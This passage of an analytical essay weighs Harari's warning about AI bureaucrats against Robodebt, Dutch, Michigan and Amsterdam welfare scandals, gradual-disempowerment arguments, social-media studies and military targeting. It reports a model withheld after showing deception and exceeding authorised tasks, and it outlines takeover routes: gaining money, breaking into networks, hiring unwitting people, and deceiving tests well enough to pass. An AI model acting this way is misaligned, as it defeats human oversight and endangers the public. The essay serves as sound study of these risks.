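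Recipients who appealed could win, and an independent tribunal rejected averaging in numerous cases. But a ruling for one person did not stop the department from using the same calculation on others. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended a system for alerting senior officials to important tribunal rulings, and recommended publishing significant first-instance decisions. These recommendations suggest how easily the department could overlook such rulings. In the Commission's view, the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the start of 2017. Alan Tudge, then the responsible minister, used information about individual recipients in the media to discourage criticism, which the Commission called an abuse of power. The scheme continued until November 2019, the month its victims began a class action.

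Redress has taken longer than the scheme lasted. In 2020 the government cancelled the debts and Prime Minister Scott Morrison apologised, according to a summary of the inquiry by APRA (2024), the Australian financial regulator. Morrison had taken the proposal to Cabinet in 2015 as social services minister. A settlement of about A$112 million followed in 2021. Justice Murphy saw little evidence at that time that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and he thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy.

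The Commission then made public thousands of documents, many of which the victims' lawyers had never seen. The victims went back to court, alleging that certain officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent. In June 2026 Justice Beach approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million without having to decide whether that was true, though he considered the case against the officials strong for the years after 2017. Many claimants can choose a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, and those who want an individual assessment may wait until July 2028. Ministers had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion, but The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

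Robodebt is therefore a poor example of an inscrutable decision. The department could have explained its calculation in one sentence. People in government concealed the legal problem. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* (2023) lists "dishonesty and collusion" among the Commissioner's findings, and adds that the ombudsman, the tribunal and other watchdogs did nothing effective to hinder the scheme. A clear letter would still have been useful, because a casual worker who learnt that the department had averaged her wages could have seen the error at once. The Commission accordingly asked for plain explanations, published rules and a clear path to review.

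### The Netherlands and Michigan

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved more opaque software, but the software was again only part of the problem. Over more than a decade, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, often demanding back a whole year's benefit over a missing document or a small unpaid contribution. For part of that time, a self-learning model selected applications for closer review, using Dutch citizenship as one factor. The official who received a flagged file did not learn why the model had selected it, which makes the case much closer to Harari's bank example than Robodebt is.

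The ruinous demands, however, came from the authority's all-or-nothing reading of the law. Parents could appeal, but the country's highest administrative court upheld that reading until 2019. Journalists, lawyers and a few members of parliament eventually exposed what had happened. A parliamentary committee condemned it in December 2020 and the government resigned a month later, but compensation has been slow.

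Michigan's unemployment agency went further in removing staff from the process. From 2013 to 2015 its computer system, MiDAS, compared claimants' records with their employers' and could issue a fraud finding without anyone reviewing the case. In some cases it spread earnings evenly over several weeks, much as Robodebt did. It sent questionnaires to online accounts that many people no longer opened, and treated silence as grounds for a fraud finding. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefit. Tens of thousands of people received such findings. The state later withdrew most of the findings, and in 2022 it agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

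### Recent systems in Amsterdam and Albania

After the childcare scandal, Amsterdam tried to do better with a model that would select welfare applications for investigation. The city chose a type of model its staff could inspect and excluded nationality and sex from the factors. An early version still flagged too many people without Dutch nationality, so the developers adjusted the training data. When the city tried the model on real applications in 2023, it was instead biased against Dutch nationals and women, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. Amsterdam abandoned the model, and a full account became public in 2025. Being able to inspect the model did not make it fair or useful, but the city limited the harm by running a trial first and being willing to stop.

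Albania's AI "minister" is a more literal version of Harari's idea, at least in name. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that Diella, until then a virtual assistant on the government's website, would take charge of public procurement and make tenders free of corruption. The presidential decree made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so the legal power stayed with an elected politician. The announcement is not evidence that software was choosing who won contracts, and if it ever does, Albanians will still know which politician is responsible.

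### Would inscrutable software have been worse?

Harari could reply that the flaw in Australia's software was unusually easy to identify. The software divided a year's income by the number of fortnights. Government lawyers could compare that rule with the Social Security Act, and they saw the conflict before the first letter went out. A model trained on thousands of old fraud cases contains no such rule. A tribunal could still cancel one person's debt, but it would struggle to say what was wrong with the method, and officials who wanted to continue could treat each defeat as an exception. Australian officials ignored objections to a rule that anyone could understand, so they would presumably have found vaguer objections even easier to ignore.

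This seems right, but how much it matters depends on what the system decides. The woman in the example can use her payslips to show whether she owes A$5,200, however the computer reached its figure, because the debt depends on what she earned in the past. No record could prove that Loomis would stay out of trouble in the future. A person can challenge that kind of prediction almost only by challenging the method, which Loomis could not see. Harari's worry about explanation is therefore stronger for sentencing, parole and deciding whom to suspect of fraud than for calculating a debt.

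We cannot use these scandals to estimate how often automated decisions go wrong. They became famous because they were enormous, and systems that work well, or whose mistakes nobody notices, do not lead to royal commissions. We cannot calculate an error rate even from the 433,000 people in Robodebt. The government had no lawful basis for claiming those debts as it did, but the 2026 settlement has a category for people who, after a proper recalculation, owed at least as much as the government had taken from them.

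Inquiries into scandals also rarely examine how many mistakes officials made before the software was introduced. The Virginia study and the Amsterdam trial did compare the software with the people already doing the work, and neither found a clear improvement.

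## Is the danger an alternative to AI takeover?

Robodebt hurt hundreds of thousands of people with a rule that can be stated in one sentence, so institutions don't need powerful AI to do harm with software. When Harari tells people to worry about AI bureaucrats rather than Terminators, he may mean only that harm through institutions is arriving sooner than a robot rebellion and gets too little attention. A reader could also take him to mean that AI takeover is not a serious risk. That claim is much stronger and doesn't follow from the first, since the same person can worry about a refused loan this year and about superintelligence in ten years.

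Harari's words support the weaker reading. In his interview with Gardels, he credited Hollywood with drawing attention to AI long before most people thought about it, but he complained that *The Terminator* had made its viewers complacent. They see nothing like Skynet around them and decide that everything is fine. He wanted them to worry more about losing control. He rejected the film's account of how that would happen, in which a machine starts from nothing, mines metal, builds factories and assembles an army. An AI that people have already installed in a bank or an army does not need to take those steps.

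The Deccan Herald's review of *Nexus* counted Harari among the "doomsayers" and connected the book to the alignment problem, the difficulty of giving an AI system goals that match what people want. James Bloodworth comes closer to presenting the everyday danger as an alternative to takeover. His Byline Times article *The Chatbot and the Bureaucrat* (2026) begins with the dread of a brown envelope from the tax office, the council or a debt collector. He answers the question of whether AI will end humanity or save it by saying that the future may be "more mundane than that". Harari also starts with everyday bureaucracy, but the future he describes doesn't stay mundane.

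### AI abilities since 2024

Harari set the robot rebellion aside in 2024 because he thought AI systems were "idiot savants". He told Gardels that AlphaGo cannot bake a cookie, and that a military system able to find a Hamas headquarters cannot build weapons. This description already fit AlphaGo better than it fit the chatbots of that year, and by late 2026 it was wrong about the best systems.

Harari listed protein folding as one of the narrow skills in his Financial Times essay that autumn. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) showed that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, with some help from specialised models. AI systems also work for much longer without help. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) described how dozens of AI agents under one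 researcher wrote a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. On 2 December, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to anyone paying $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026). Dots can send email and buy things through the accounts a user connects.

None of this shows that an AI system could seize a country. People chose the goals and supplied the computers. Proofs are also unusual in that a program can check every line, which isn't possible for a coup or an economic policy. And an AI system trying to take power would face opponents. But Harari can no longer dismiss a takeover by saying that AI is good at only one thing at a time.

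A model can also be capable and hard to trust. In September 2026 Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. These faults matter for Harari's scenario as much as for Skynet's, because a bank clerk who misleads supervisors and exceeds his authority is dangerous whether or not he wants to take over.

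OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 after finding the problem is also evidence that people were still in charge. But this was easy to do because no hospital or ministry depended on the model yet. The episode therefore doesn't show that anyone could withdraw billions of AI bureaucrats already at work, which Harari doubts.

Harari's argument about bureaucrats assumed that AI has narrow skills, but it holds without that assumption. If a lawyer with one narrow skill can be powerful inside a legal system, an AI system with many skills can be more powerful still. Harari still uses the argument. *Bureaucracy is AI's habitat (Yuval Noah Harari)* (Neely, 2026) summarised a talk from Milan, published on 30 October, in which Harari observed that a banker who cannot use an axe can still clear a forest by moving documents through the financial system. Neely, who advises companies on AI, found the talk's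 forecasts speculative but accepted the narrower point that a system has institutional power once an organisation connects its output to money and permissions, whatever anyone calls it.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the academic work closest to Harari's warning, explains how such power could become permanent. It argues that institutions serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, strike and boycott, but mostly because institutions have never been able to run without people. About 60% of American GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, so companies need people as both workers and customers. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, and even a dictator needs police officers who will obey.

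If a government raises $90 of every $100 in tax from workers and $10 from AI companies, it loses $45 when half the workers stop paying in protest. If AI then takes over most of the work and the two shares are reversed, the same protest costs the government $5. The constitution is the same and everyone can still vote, but ministers have much less reason to give in. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue and can give less attention to their citizens.

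Competition pushes institutions in this direction. A company that has people check every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps human officers may fear a rival that has replaced them. Companies that profit from the change can then spend the money on lobbying and advertising for more of it. Taxing AI companies to support everyone who has lost a job is a sensible remedy, but even this may backfire, because citizens would depend on a government that no longer depends on them.

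People as a whole could lose influence even if no AI system plotted anything and each one did exactly what its bank or ministry asked. This is the main difference between *Gradual Disempowerment* and the usual takeover scenario, and it fits Harari's AI bureaucrats well.

Kulveit and colleagues also explain why rulers might prefer such bureaucrats. Human officials use judgement when applying the law and sometimes refuse orders. If rulers can control them, AI officials would not take bribes, build a power base or object on grounds of conscience. Robodebt is a warning against relying too much on human conscience, though some government lawyers did object.

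Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and eventually what the law is. A small part of this has happened. Dunn (2026) reported in *The silent coup*, a New Statesman article, that a British act of parliament contained text written by a language model and that the officials who knew had decided not to publicise it. But Parliament still had to pass the act, so AI helped draft it without taking over the power to legislate.

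*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts a loss of influence as a takeover only if people lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and permanently lose every realistic means of getting it back. Delegation alone doesn't qualify, since people delegate decisions all the time and change the arrangement later. No scandal so far comes close to meeting this test, since Australia ended Robodebt and Amsterdam abandoned its model.

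### Objections and later evidence

The economist Tyler Cowen called the argument one of the smarter ones he had seen but remained "very far from convinced". In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), he asked when humans had ever been in control, and objected that Kulveit and colleagues give no real reason to expect AI systems to collude against people. He thought Chinese and American systems were unlikely to cooperate much. This objection partly misses the argument, which relies on competition and doesn't require collusion. Rival companies can each replace their staff without coordinating. Cowen is more persuasive about ownership. If AI remains cheap to copy, many people may own it, and they will have some power even if nobody needs their labour.

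In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson argues that when wages disappear, income goes to whoever owns the capital, and the owners are people. Most of humanity could lose out badly while a few company heads and politicians became more powerful than ever. He argues that those few would lose control too only if their AI systems were misaligned, because a truthful assistant would warn them what was coming. Davidson guesses that a world in which everyone loses power to well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power among humans or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He also thinks a slow process would give people time to respond, and that handing decisions to AI could be good if it made them better than we do.

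Defenders of the argument reply that formal power can become ceremonial. Britain collects taxes in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends them. The comparison also counts against them, because English kings lost their power partly by force, when Parliament's side fought a civil war and beheaded one of them. Davidson's objection seems right about the near future, in which identifiable people own the systems and give the orders. It is less convincing over decades, if those people come to rely on AI for everything they know about their own institutions.

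People might also fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual decline show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The feedback loops in these scenarios only make matters worse, whereas real societies also produce unions, protests and hostile governments. He expects major conflict, possibly before the technology is very advanced, because people respond to what they believe is coming. A rumour of insolvency can ruin a sound bank in the same way. Jedlička's argument makes a smooth decline less likely, but the resistance could still fail. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to help states predict and suppress unrest.

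Nobody has yet tested the whole argument. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents one version as a flowchart, from widespread use of AI to lost jobs and finally to people who cannot afford to live. A flowchart makes the steps explicit but gives no evidence that one leads to the next.

The closest thing to a measurement concerns individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or lead the user to act against their own values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Some users asked dozens of times for the exact wording of romantic messages and apparently sent them, and a few later regretted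 it, saying "it wasn't me".

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell why, and the kind of user who submits ratings may have changed. Users also rated these cases more favorably than average, which supports Harari's suspicion that people will give up control willingly. But a person who lets a chatbot write love letters has not lost a vote or a right of appeal. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom (Douglas and Duvenaud) also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe institutional disempowerment as more permanent and structural than what they measured.

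### Sudden takeover without a robot army

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known advocates of halting advanced AI, expect something much faster. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow AI systems through training without choosing their exact goals. A system far more intelligent than people could end up with aims nobody intended, and people would be an obstacle to those aims. It would not need robots at the start, because it could obtain money, break into computer networks, and pay or persuade people to do its physical work. Those people might not know who employed them.

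Harari, Yudkowsky and Soares therefore agree that the film gets the method wrong, but they differ over how the AI gets its position. In Harari's account, institutions appoint AI systems openly and then cannot manage without them. The superintelligence Yudkowsky and Soares describe would not need to be appointed, but an appointment would help it. Takeover would be easier if a government had already let AI systems make payments, order supplies and manage its networks, so AI bureaucrats could be a route to a sudden takeover as well as a slow one.

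Harari himself has described something in between, a palace coup in which the plotter is an AI bureaucrat. He told Gardels that no democratic revolution ever toppled a Roman emperor, while powerful subordinates overthrew, murdered or manipulated dozens of them. A dictator who adopts AI takes on a subordinate he has no chance of controlling.

Speed matters because legal challenges take time. They helped to end Robodebt, but only after it had run for more than four years, and a lawsuit would be no use against a takeover that lasted a week. But the case for a sudden takeover depends on predictions about systems more intelligent than any yet built, and it is difficult to test. OpenAI caught GPT-6.1 misbehaving, but a system good enough at deception would pass the tests, so a clean result offers only limited reassurance.

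A person can take both dangers seriously. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, warns that things could go wrong "earlier, faster and more dramatically", but he considers gradual disempowerment a major problem even in worlds that survive the faster threats. A society that kept AI from turning against it could still gradually hand its power to obedient AI systems.

### Do companies and officials hold the power?

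Many critics reject both stories because the stories treat AI as the one taking power. At the end of January 2025, an automated email invited 2.3 million American government employees to leave their jobs by replying with the word "Resign". *A Fork in the Road* (Salvaggio, 2025) uses the email to introduce its argument that AI is an "excuse" that lets powerful people act at a distance from those they affect. The Trump administration had decided to cut the workforce, and that decision did not require an AI system with goals of its own.

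In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Science, 2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues offer a theoretical basis for this objection. They compare large models to markets and bureaucracies, which also condense more information than any person could handle into a usable summary. A price does this for the economy and a census category does it for a population, but each leaves something out. A model is likely to be least accurate about situations that were rare in its training data, which could hurt applicants with unusual lives. Farrell and colleagues think talk of superintelligent agents distracts from questions such as who owns the models and who gains from them.

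Farrell and Shalizi returned to the subject in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, with an example from nineteenth-century Chicago. Grain traders sorted wheat into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. The owners of the grain elevators mixed good wheat with worse so that the blend just qualified for a higher grade, and kept the profit. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to organise against a system that looked technical. The grades had no aims of their own, but the elevator owners could use them to move money from one group to another.

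Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, comparable in importance to electricity or the internet. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier inventions.

Events have weakened one part of this objection. Farrell and colleagues wrote in 2025 that large models were fundamentally different from intelligent agents and that making them bigger would not change this. By the end of 2026, companies were selling models that plan, write to people and spend money. The political half has held up better, because companies still decide what to build and their customers decide what to connect it to.

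### What the experiments on social media show

Harari's main example, social media, can be used to test who is responsible. He told Gardels that the algorithms had spread outrage without anyone instructing them to, and that this had put American democracy in danger.

Milli and colleagues' *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025) compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm chose for its users with the posts those users would have seen in chronological order. Among political posts, 62% of the algorithm's choices expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility to the other political side, compared with 38%. Users did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm chose. Harari is therefore right that ranking for engagement favours anger, although anger was already common in the chronological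 feed.

Whether this changes people is a separate question. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi and colleagues recruited 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) during the 2024 American election campaign. For ten days, a browser extension moved hostile and antidemocratic political posts up or down their feeds. Users who saw fewer of these posts felt warmer towards the other party, and those who saw more felt colder, by about two points on a 100-point scale. The effect is real but small compared with the "big catastrophe" Harari described to Gardels. Years of exposure might have a larger effect, or people might get used to it.

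In both studies, a different ranking produced a different feed. The company had chosen engagement as the goal, presumably because attention sells advertising, and it could have chosen another. Milli and colleagues found that ranking posts by what users said they wanted would reduce anger, though it might also show them less from the other side. As Harari says, the algorithm increased engagement in a way its makers may not have foreseen, but once researchers had documented the effect, keeping engagement as the goal was a human decision.

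### AI bureaucrats at war

The contrast between bureaucrats and killer robots is weakest in war, where a bureaucrat can decide who dies by drawing up a list. Harari told Gardels that people may pull the trigger while AI gives the orders.

The American military used an AI-enabled system of this kind, Palantir's Maven, in the war on Iran that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages one every 86 seconds, but we can't infer from this how long anyone spent on each target, since many teams can work at once and planners may have prepared some targets long before.

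One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, and the cause is disputed. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). These accounts don't entirely contradict each other. If an old record still listed the building as a military site, the software could have worked as designed and passed the error on, and a human analyst with the same record might have made the same mistake. It would then matter whether the system's speed left anyone time to notice the error.

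Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, June 2026). A human signature does not show whether anyone weighed the case, and the dispute over Israel's targeting in Gaza was about the same question. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control over such systems may shrink in steps so small that people cede authority before they can detect the change, and calls for a formal framework to define the problem. Records of who checked the Minab target, and for how long, would be more useful than any theory. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.
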